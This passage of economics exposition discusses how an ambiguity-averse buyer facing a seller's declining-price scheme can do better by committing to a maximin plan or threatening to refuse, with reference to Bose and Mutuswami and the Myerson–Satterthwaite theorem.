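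But making the set rectangular doesn't necessarily protect the buyer. In the example, the set would have to include a 10% risk at every step. Starting from 0.99, waiting for 0.50 would then have a worst-case value below 0.01, while planning to buy at 0.91 would be worth about 0.04. This added pessimism would make her consistent, because she would plan to buy at 0.91 from the start, but the seller would get the same price as before.

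The buyer does better by keeping her original beliefs and binding herself to her original plan, for example by telling an agent to buy only at 0.50. This guarantees her an expected gain of 0.45. It is also the maximin strategy for the whole sale. Similarly, a player in a repeated game does better with a maximin strategy for the whole game than by repeating a one-round strategy. If the seller knew buyers would do this, he might not let the price fall so far, but he would lose the advantage of making them reconsider at every step.

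The buyer could also refuse to take part. She would lose almost nothing by her own worst-case measure, because the seller leaves her with almost nothing. Threatening to refuse can help if the seller hears the threat before he chooses how to sell, and if he would set a low fixed price without hidden rules. In the example with values of 2 and 1, a fixed price of 1 would give a high-value buyer a gain of 1. In the example with values of 1, 2 and 4, the seller would return to a fixed price of 4, from which no buyer gains.

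Once the seller has committed to his rules, a buyer who refuses gets nothing, and he can make refusing unattractive by offering her a small certain gain. In the auction with two buyers, refusing also leaves the good to the other buyer. In Bose and Mutuswami's version, the seller takes almost all the gains, but nearly every trade that would benefit both sides goes ahead, and refusal would prevent those trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that without ambiguity, no voluntary arrangement can make every such trade happen unless an outsider subsidises it.
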